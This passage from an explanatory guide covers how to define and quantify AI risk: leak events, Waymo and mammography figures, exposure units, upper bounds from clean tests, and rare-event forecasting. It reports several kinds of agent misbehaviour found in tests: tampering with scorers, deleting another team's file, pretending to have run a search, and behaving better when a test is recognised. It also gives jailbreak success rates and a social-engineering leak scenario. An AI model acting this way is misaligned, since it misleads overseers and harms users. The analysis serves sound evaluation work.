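The event requires the listed data, so a first name alone does not count. The words "the agent sends" exclude leaks by employees, which the company may want to report separately.

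An event can pass the clarity test and still happen without the company finding out. If the ex-husband's story is convincing, the log looks like any other conversation, and the company may learn of the leak only if his ex-wife complains. It is better to keep the leak as the event and state how the company looked for it, for example by following up complaints and reviewing a random sample of logs. Failed identity checks are easy to find, but counting them would miss this leak because the ex-husband passed the check.

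### How the choice of event changes Waymo's results

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes figures that show how much a risk level depends on the event chosen. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Event | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
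|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers a serious injury or dies | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Someone suffers an injury of any severity | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opens in the Waymo car, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

These events suit the clarity test because an airbag either opens or doesn't, and "serious" refers to a code that police officers enter in their crash reports. Waymo also has a good reason for writing "serious injury or worse", since a technology that caused only fatal crashes would look very safe if only serious injuries were counted. Severity thresholds should therefore normally set a minimum, with no upper limit.

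The figures don't support a conclusion about deaths alone. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

The results vary more by type of crash. The next table gives the number of Waymo crashes, followed by the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | With any injury | With an airbag opening in any vehicle |
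|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 against 404 (96% lower) | 12 against 241 (95% lower) |
| Single vehicle | 2 against 72 (97% lower) | 0 against 54 (100% lower) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 against 68 (82% lower) | 3 against 23 (87% lower) |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 against 169 (48% lower) | 34 against 57 (41% lower) |
| Head-on | Not listed | 9 against 13 (not significant) |
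| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 23 against 55 (59% lower) | 19 against 30 (not significant) |
| With a pedestrian | 7 against 93 (93% lower) | Not listed |
| With a cyclist | 9 against 65 (86% lower) | Not listed |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 against 43 (82% lower) | Not listed |
| All others | 3 against 20 (85% lower) | 2 against 9 (79% lower) |

Waymo does better than human drivers in every row, but its advantage is much larger for crashes at intersections than for head-on crashes.

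Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the category combines two events that most people would want to separate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), separates them for about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, with an uncertainty range from 65% less often to 3% more often. Both counts are small, at two crashes of the first kind and thirteen of the second, but the first result is more informative about how well the software drives.

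Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. If a cyclist swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a van, the crash would not count. Excluding these crashes makes the comparison fairer, but it omits harm that the car could have helped cause.

The severity threshold can reverse the result. Until the rules changed in 2025, American driverless car companies had to report almost any contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) mentions that a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police.

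That question fails the clarity test, because a clairvoyant without judgement can't tell what a reasonable person would do. The researchers handled this about as well as anyone could. They required two of the three authors to agree, discussed the remaining cases and allowed "maybe" as an answer. They also checked their answers against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 16% of the "no" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases.

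For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" for 25 incidents, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Dividing each possible count of Waymo crashes by the same 50 million miles gives very different comparisons:

- All 372 incidents: 7.4 per million miles, or 83% more than human drivers.
- "Yes" and "maybe": 1.28 per million miles, or 68% fewer.
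- "Yes" only: 0.5 per million miles, or 88% fewer.

Teoh and colleagues publish the middle comparison, and including the "maybe" cases was the cautious choice. The first comparison is unfair because it compares Waymo's minor collisions with only the human crashes that were reported to police. But a critic could still use it in a headline by calling both sides "crashes".

A description should also define what counts as one event. Police in the United States recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, since many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that comparing its own crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make its cars look worse than they are. The same question arises if the customer agent sends one stranger a file with 300 addresses. That is one message but 300 customers with a leaked address, and the company should say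 which it counts before it converts the count to a rate per conversation or per year.

### Three results from one breast-screening trial

The comparison favours Waymo's AI system for almost every sensible choice of event. Results were more mixed in a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read them and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

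*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, 29% more than the 5.0 found by radiologists without it.

The trial found no significant difference in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

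Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers between screenings ("interval cancers") per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but they did not show that AI lowered it.

AI-supported screening did better on the first outcome and about the same on the second, but its effect on the third is uncertain. A hospital that reported only that AI "lowers the risk of screening errors" would conflate the three outcomes.

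The first outcome also differs from the others because finding a cancer is not an unwanted event. It is good news if the cancer would otherwise have harmed the woman. But some tumours would never have caused symptoms, and treating them does harm without any benefit. Doctors call finding such a tumour *overdiagnosis*. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 0.70 as the upper end of the uncertainty range for that reduction, which is still only half of 1.4. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening, and might have appeared later or never.

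In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody can observe what a treated tumour would have done without treatment.

The same problem affects *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening finds. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, which sounds as if AI clearly reduced the risk of a missed cancer. The formula is

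sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

With the rounded rates above, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% for the AI group and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74% for the control group. If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%. The interval cancer rate measures a patient's chance of getting a clear result and then a cancer diagnosis before her next appointment.

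### Which harms belong in a safety report

So far the harms have been fairly conventional ones, such as injuries, missed cancers and leaked addresses. People disagree about how many other kinds of harm a report on "safety" should cover.

Safety engineering has traditionally covered harm to human health, property and the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the concept of safety has since widened to include new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction. They argue that it has also widened to include milder harm, such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, where engineers once looked mainly for death, injury and severe psychological damage. Nick Haslam, the psychologist who coined "concept creep", described a similar change in "bullying", which once meant repeated, deliberate aggression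 among children and now includes adults shunning a colleague.

One benefit of the wider use of "AI safety" is that developers have to spell out which harms they mean, because they can no longer assume that everyone knows. But Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes too broad to use. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares the wider use of the term to making America's workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well as physical injuries. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good overall.

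In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven colleagues (2025) would add psychological harm to safety assessments, partly because of the experience with social media. They would leave out systemic harms, which they consider intractable for current safety methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a much broader view, in which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI, whether that harm is biased hiring or a catastrophe. They object to arbitrary distinctions between harms and want people to judge each effort on its merits. They also think researchers who study social harms should have a voice when politicians discuss AI safety.

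These positions conflict less than they seem to, at least for someone writing a report. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, and a field can cover every harm from AI even if each report covers only a few. Fearnley and colleagues are concerned with what safety assessors can handle with their existing methods. A writer can consistently call discrimination a safety issue while stating in the report that a particular assessment had no way to measure it.

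However, the distinction between psychological and systemic harm is a poor guide to what an assessor can check. Psychological harm can be very hard to define precisely, and Fearnley and Habli note that current laws do not define it. "The agent upsets customers" fails the clarity test, so the company would have to replace it with something like "a customer writes in a follow-up survey that the conversation left them distressed". Some systemic harms are easier to check. For example, the company could define the unwanted state of affairs as the agent wrongly refusing refunds to customers who write in Spanish at least one and a half times as often as to those who write in English. Other systemic harms, such as "the agent weakens trust between citizens", would be much harder to check.

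*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to turn a broad harm into something checkable. Because fundamental rights are often indeterminate and open to different interpretations, the paper proposes starting with a general use of AI and narrowing it to specific scenarios. For example, the assessor breaks "AI in law enforcement" down into facial recognition, predictive policing or the evaluation of evidence, and asks which rights each could infringe. For the customer agent, "harm to privacy" could lead to the scenario in which the ex-husband obtains an address, and also to one in which the agent guesses from a customer's orders that she is pregnant and mentions it in a chat that her family can read.

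The company's wording covers only addresses, phone numbers and payment details, so the guess about the pregnancy wouldn't count as a leak. With an event this narrow, the company could pass every check on leaks while the agent embarrassed customers daily. Going back to "harm to privacy" would include the guess, but the two auditors would again count different things. The company could instead keep "harm to privacy" as a heading and list the specific events under it, along with any harms it considered but could not define as events.

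## From a test result to a risk over a stated amount of use

The company now defines a leak as its agent sending a customer's address, phone number or payment details to the wrong person, so anyone can check whether one has happened. In its next report, it puts the risk of a leak at "one in a million". Readers might take this to mean one conversation in a million, one customer in a million, or one chance in a million that a leak ever happens. These readings differ in their *exposure unit*, the amount of use that a risk level applies to.

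### What a 40% chance of rain refers to

Weather forecasts have the same problem. Gasiola and colleagues give three readings of a 40% chance of rain tomorrow. It may mean that rain falls at some point on 40% of days with similar conditions. It may mean that the chance of rain is 40% at any given minute, so rain should fall for about 40% of the day. Or it may mean that rain is certain, but only over about 40% of the area.

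They add that on the minute-by-minute reading, rain at some point in the day is close to certain. That holds for showery weather, but not when a large front will either soak the region all day or miss it entirely. In that case, each minute has a 40% chance of rain and so does the whole day. How fast the chance of rain grows with time therefore depends on how strongly the weather in one minute is correlated with the weather in the next, and a similar question arises for an AI agent's conversations.

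Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, tested how the public understands such forecasts. In autumn 2002 they questioned 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. Participants picked the best and the worst of three explanations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the explanation about days. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of participants in each European city did. Europeans most often chose 30% of the time as the best explanation and 30% of the days as the worst.

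How many people misunderstand the forecast probably depends on the wording of the options. "Days like tomorrow" is an odd phrase, and an American study from 1980 that used longer explanations found that only 3% of participants chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. Most confused rain at one place with rain somewhere in the forecast area. The misreading did little harm in the one decision that Gigerenzer and colleagues asked about. People took an umbrella at an average forecast of 51% to 56%, whichever explanation they preferred.

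Misunderstanding what a percentage refers to can matter more in medicine than in weather forecasting. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in every ten had one, but many patients expected something to go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The remedy is to name the *reference class*, the set of cases that a percentage refers to. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain could add that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction.

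AI companies can report the chance of harm in one interaction or the chance of harm at some point in a year, a choice that Gasiola and colleagues point to. The yearly chance is much higher because it accumulates over every user and every month. The EU AI Act's definition of risk doesn't specify which one a company should report.

### From one conversation to a year of service

Suppose that the chance of a leak is *p* in each conversation and that conversations are independent, so that a leak in one makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of no leak in one conversation is 1 − *p*, and the chance of no leak in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

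1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The expected number of leaks is simply *n* × *p*. At one leak per million conversations, the customer agent's figures come out as follows.

| Amount of use | Conversations | Chance of at least one leak | Expected number of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| One day | About 5,500 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| One month | About 167,000 | 15% | 0.17 |
| One year | 2 million | 86% | 2 |
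| Five years | 10 million | Over 99.99% | 10 |

The last two columns nearly agree when the numbers are small, so they are easy to confuse when the numbers are larger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time. The paper correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but a footnote treats this as the chance of at least one, which is 63%. The error doesn't affect the paper's results. A company that made the same error in a report would be saying that a leak is certain every day, when more than a third of days would have none.

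A yearly report should give both the chance of at least one leak and the expected number of leaks. The chance is practically 100% both for an agent that leaks 20 addresses a year and for one that leaks 2,000, so the expected number is needed to tell them apart.

Neither figure is the risk that a particular customer's address will be leaked. Her address would leak in somebody else's conversation, so this could happen even if she never contacts the agent. If the company has 500,000 customers and leaks two addresses a year, her chance of being one of the two is about 1 in 250,000 a year. That is the right figure to give her, but a poor one to give a regulator who is responsible for all 500,000 customers.

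For a safeguard against deliberate misuse, it is useful to state the risk per attacker. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These are not the chances that a determined attacker succeeds, because that attacker can try many times. In fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that failed once may fail every time, while an attacker may learn from failures or lose the account.

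### What a clean test rules out

So far the company has assumed a rate of one in a million. Its evidence is a test of 3,000 conversations in which the agent leaked nothing. The observed leak rate was zero, but an agent that leaked once in 10,000 conversations would probably have passed the same test.

A better summary is the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The company looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

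(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.1% per conversation (3 divided by the number of conversations). If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have found a leak. Over 2 million conversations a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 2,000 leaks.

| True rate per conversation | Expected leaks a year | Chance that 3,000 test conversations contain none |
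|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 5% |

The test is good evidence against thousands of leaks a year, but it is almost useless for distinguishing two leaks a year from 20, because the agent would very probably pass in either case. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean test conversations, which is more than the agent handles in a year.

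The probability that the rate is below 0.1% depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test as well as on the test result, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. If the company had considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the calculation would give almost exactly the same limit. If separate software blocks any message that contains another customer's address, the company might justify a much lower limit, but it should then cite that software as its evidence, not the 3,000 conversations.

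Gasiola and colleagues associate reporting zero for unseen harms with frequentists, who understand probability as a long-run frequency. This is a little unfair, because the upper bound calculated above is also frequentist. But their wider point holds. An assessor can report the upper end of the uncertainty range to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation, and the lower end is always zero after a test that finds no harm.

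With so little data, a precise figure is misleading. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends bands, such as orders of magnitude, for new or rare events with severe consequences. The company could write "between one in 10 million and one in 100,000 conversations" and explain why it thinks the rate is so far below the limit from its test.

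### When conversations depend on one another

The figure of 86% a year assumes that leaks in different conversations are independent. Suppose instead that leaks come only from faulty software updates. Nine years out of ten have no leaks, and in the tenth a bad update exposes 20 addresses. The average is still two leaks a year, because averages add up whether or not the conversations share a cause. But the chance of any leak in a year is 10% instead of 86%. If the company reported only that chance, an agent with rare but large leaks would look much safer than one with small, frequent leaks.

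People can also make leaks dependent on one another. A fraudster who finds a story that fools the agent will use it again and may pass it on, which makes further leaks more likely. A company that spots the first leak and fixes the cause makes them less likely.

Dependence among the test conversations is a bigger problem, because it makes the test smaller than it looks. If the company wrote 30 scripts and ran 100 slight variations of each, the agent might handle all variations of a script in the same way. In the extreme case, the company has 30 independent observations instead of 3,000. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to 9.5% per conversation, or 190,000 leaks a year. A report that gives the number of test conversations should therefore also give the number of distinct situations.

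Even a very large sample doesn't help if the test leaves out the conversations most likely to cause a leak. The testers may have played only honest customers, while one in 1,000 real conversations is with someone trying to steal an address. If the agent falls for one in ten of these attempts, it will leak 200 addresses a year and still pass every test that uses only honest customers.

### Forecasting failures that the test never showed

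Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a test in which no unwanted behaviour appeared (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. The paper calls the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If a query looks harmless after one answer, sampling thousands more may reveal a small but measurable elicitation probability.

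The forecast depends on how fast the worst queries get worse as their number grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues draw on the statistics of extreme values and assume that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous queries in the test and then substitute a larger *n*. For example, the most dangerous of 100 queries might have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 might have 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries should elicit the behavior about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60.

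To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

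They also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer when each query gets a single reply. Since queries differ, the formula for repeated use becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the elicitation probabilities. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was about 20-fold. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

An error of that size would be tolerable for a company that has to choose between "two leaks a year" and "2,000 leaks a year". The customer agent's step from 3,000 conversations to 2 million is also within the range that was tested, where "deployments" were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. But Jones and colleagues drew their test and "deployment" queries from the same source, and their method doesn't address whether real customers resemble the testers.

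Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, because producing thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues removed this limitation by altering a model's internal signals to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe copy leaks an address in one answer out of ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate for the original is one in a million. This technique, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly querying the original model.

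Their experiments on five small models also show that testing one answer per query reveals little about the risk over repeated use. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful queries, 1.6% of the queries got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the queries got at least one harmful answer. For another model, Phi-4, paraphrasing a question about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. A company that tests only one phrasing of "What's my ex-wife's new address?" therefore learns little about the risk from other phrasings.

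Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents its model from a developer usually lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works without this access, and reports using it on 12 models to estimate how often prompts trigger extreme use of computing resources. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe copy by letting the original model write and repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. This suits safety work, where a false assurance usually does more harm than a false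 alarm.

### Testing on real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to make test queries more like real ones. They took anonymised conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check how well each test result had forecast its behaviour.

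The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. A conventional test with deliberately difficult prompts was correct 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

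Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. If the customer company's forecast of leaks were wrong by the same factor, the company would expect 34 leaks a year and get 704. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, which they think can be fixed.

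Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure if it includes too few conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula for repeated use, the chance is about 10%.

### When the test counts something other than the harm

The *test event* is the behaviour that an evaluation counts, and it often differs from the harm that readers care about. When Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence about a poison, they missed every correct answer that was worded differently, which can make the risk look too small. They also counted the sentence even if nobody could have used it to hurt anyone, which can make the risk look too large.

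The link between the two has this form:

P(harm) = P(test event) × P(harm if the test event occurs) + P(harm without the test event)

Suppose the company tests how often its agent skips the identity check. The agent skips it in one conversation out of 20,000, and one skipped check in 100 ends with a stranger receiving an address. That gives one leak per 2 million conversations. Another leak per 2 million comes from people like the ex-husband, who pass the check with a convincing story, so the total is one leak per million conversations. If engineers halve the rate of skipped checks measured in the test, leaks fall by only 25%.

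The same care applies to Gray Swan's December 2026 results on cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray Swan Safety Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

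The percentage counts deleting a colleague's file and tampering with a score each as one instance of cheating. Outside a test, deleting the file is a harm in itself, while tampering with the score may harm nobody or may lead a company to release faulty software. The percentage is also an average over scenarios. A model would get the 8.0% that Gray Swan reports for Gemini 4 Neon if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Someone whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would then face a much higher risk than everyone else.

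Multiplying 0.8% by 2 million to predict 16,000 incidents a year for a customer agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra would be meaningless, because handling refunds may lead an agent to cheat far more or far less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do, and most of the cheating might not hurt a customer. The test results are more useful for comparing models. A gap as wide as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is a good reason to prefer the model with the lower rate for similar work, even if neither rate holds for that work.

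The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating signals bigger trouble where the stakes are higher. That is a plausible reason to run tests with higher stakes, but it doesn't give the probability of cheating when the stakes are higher. A model could be more careful when an error would be serious, or more inclined to cheat because the task is harder.

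Rates of "cheating" from different tests may not be comparable, because the tests can define cheating differently and set different tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of 475 runs. The tasks were to find a hidden "flag" in computer systems, and AISI counted any shortcut to the goal that broke the rules or fell outside the task as cheating. A reader comparing that 11.4% with Gray Swan's 0.8% for a later OpenAI model could not tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the tests.

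Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task designed to tempt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when informed in an added line that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, Williams and colleagues found that a model could identify 99–100% of conventional test runs as tests, while mistaking only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If models behave better when they notice a test, conventional tests will tend to make them look safer than they are.

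### A network without defenders

Test conditions can also make a result overstate the risk. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a simulated company network whose builders had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. Both models broke into it in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and it warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. According to its blog post on the test, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended.

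The following table compares what the two sets of results allow a reader to conclude.

| Test | Conditions | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 25 set scenarios, with an average over all of them | "GPT-6.2 Astra cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios." | "GPT-6.2 Astra will harm 0.8% of a company's customers." |
| Network | Safeguards off, no active defenders, extra access at the start | "Without safeguards, both models can break into an undefended network of this kind." | "Anyone with a public account can use these models to break into a defended network." |

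The network test measured the damage that the safeguards have to prevent, which is useful to know if somebody steals the model or gets around the safeguards. It did not measure how well the safeguards work, so it does not show that the public versions are harmless either.

Success in every run also leaves the true success rate uncertain when there are few runs. By the same reasoning as for a clean test, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

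### Conditions that stop holding

A report can state its conditions correctly and still mislead if they don't hold in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had not covered some contractor traffic. A risk rating that assumes working filters doesn't apply to that traffic, even if it is accurate for the rest. The gap alone doesn't prove that anyone obtained dangerous help.

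A small gap can dominate the total. Suppose the customer agent leaks once per million conversations with its identity check and once per 1,000 without it. If a configuration error turns the check off for 1% of conversations, the average rate is

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11 per million

The company should then expect 22 leaks a year instead of two, and 20 of them will come from the 1% of conversations that its risk estimate left out. As well as writing "with identity checks in place", the company should therefore measure what share of conversations the check covers, and treat a fall in that share as a reason to withdraw the risk level until it has worked out a new one.

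### Choosing the unit with the lowest figure

With so many defensible units, a company can engage in "risk hacking" without making a single false statement. The customer company could choose any of these figures for leaks:

| What the company reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Leaks found in 3,000 test conversations | 0 |
| Estimated chance per conversation | 0.0001% |
| Estimated chance per customer per year | 0.0004% |
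| Upper bound from the test, per conversation | 0.1% |
| Estimated chance of at least one leak in a year | 86% |
| Estimated number of leaks in a year | 2 |
| Upper bound from the test, number of leaks in a year | 2,000 |

The company would prefer one of the figures at the top, and a campaigner against the agent would prefer the last one. Choosing a figure that suits one's interests is even easier when the individual harms are small. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where a single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but thousands of posts could have a serious effect. A platform that assessed each post separately would report a low risk for all of them.

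They conclude that no single interpretation of probability suits every case, and they suggest requiring estimates under several. For the customer agent, a reasonable minimum would be the chance per conversation, the expected number of events per year, the upper bound from the test and the test conditions. Most of this takes no extra work, because the expected number is just the chance per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations.

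Reporting several figures can still mislead readers. A company could print the lowest figure in large type and put the others in an appendix, or add so many that nobody finds the one that matters. It could also report the risk of leaks in every unit and give no figures for harmful advice. Regulators and large customers can prevent some of this by fixing the events and units before the tests begin, when nobody knows which choice will give the lowest number.

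## What "low risk" measures: probability, closeness or normality

If the company writes that the risk of its agent leaking a customer's data in one conversation is "low", most readers will probably take this to mean that a leak is improbable. But the company's engineers might mean that several things would have to go wrong before a leak could happen, or that a leak would be odd enough to need an explanation. These three readings correspond to the probabilistic, modal and normic accounts of risk, which can give different risk levels for the same agent.

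### Two bombs with the same odds

Pritchard bases his case for the modal account on two bomb plots, which Ebert and colleagues retell. A scientist hides a large bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. In the first plot, the bomb explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. The odds against this are about 14 million to one.

In the second plot, the bomb explodes only if three things all happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs (about two kilometres). The worst team left in the FA Cup, an English football competition, must beat the best by at least ten goals. The Queen of England must spontaneously decide to say a complete sentence in Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against all three happening are also 14 million to one.

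Pritchard considers the first plot far riskier and thinks that anyone forced to choose should prefer the second. The first bomb goes off if a few coloured balls fall in a certain way, which could easily happen, whereas much about the world would have to be different for the second to go off. Since the probabilities and the explosions are the same, Pritchard concludes that the level of risk must depend on how easily the event could happen.

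Ebert and colleagues suspect that the odds in the second plot are wrong. When they asked bookmakers about similar football results, one offered 5,000 to 1, and others refused to quote any odds for one of the events. If the three events were independent and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 125 billion, almost 9,000 times smaller than Pritchard's figure. Someone who privately disbelieves the stated odds could therefore call the second bomb safer based on probability alone.

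They also mention psychological explanations. People tend to overrate the probability of things they can easily imagine, and it is easier to imagine six lottery numbers than the Queen breaking into Polish. Earlier experiments by Heath and Tversky found that sports fans would rather bet on sport than on pure chance, even when they consider the odds equal.

### How 105 people judged the bombs

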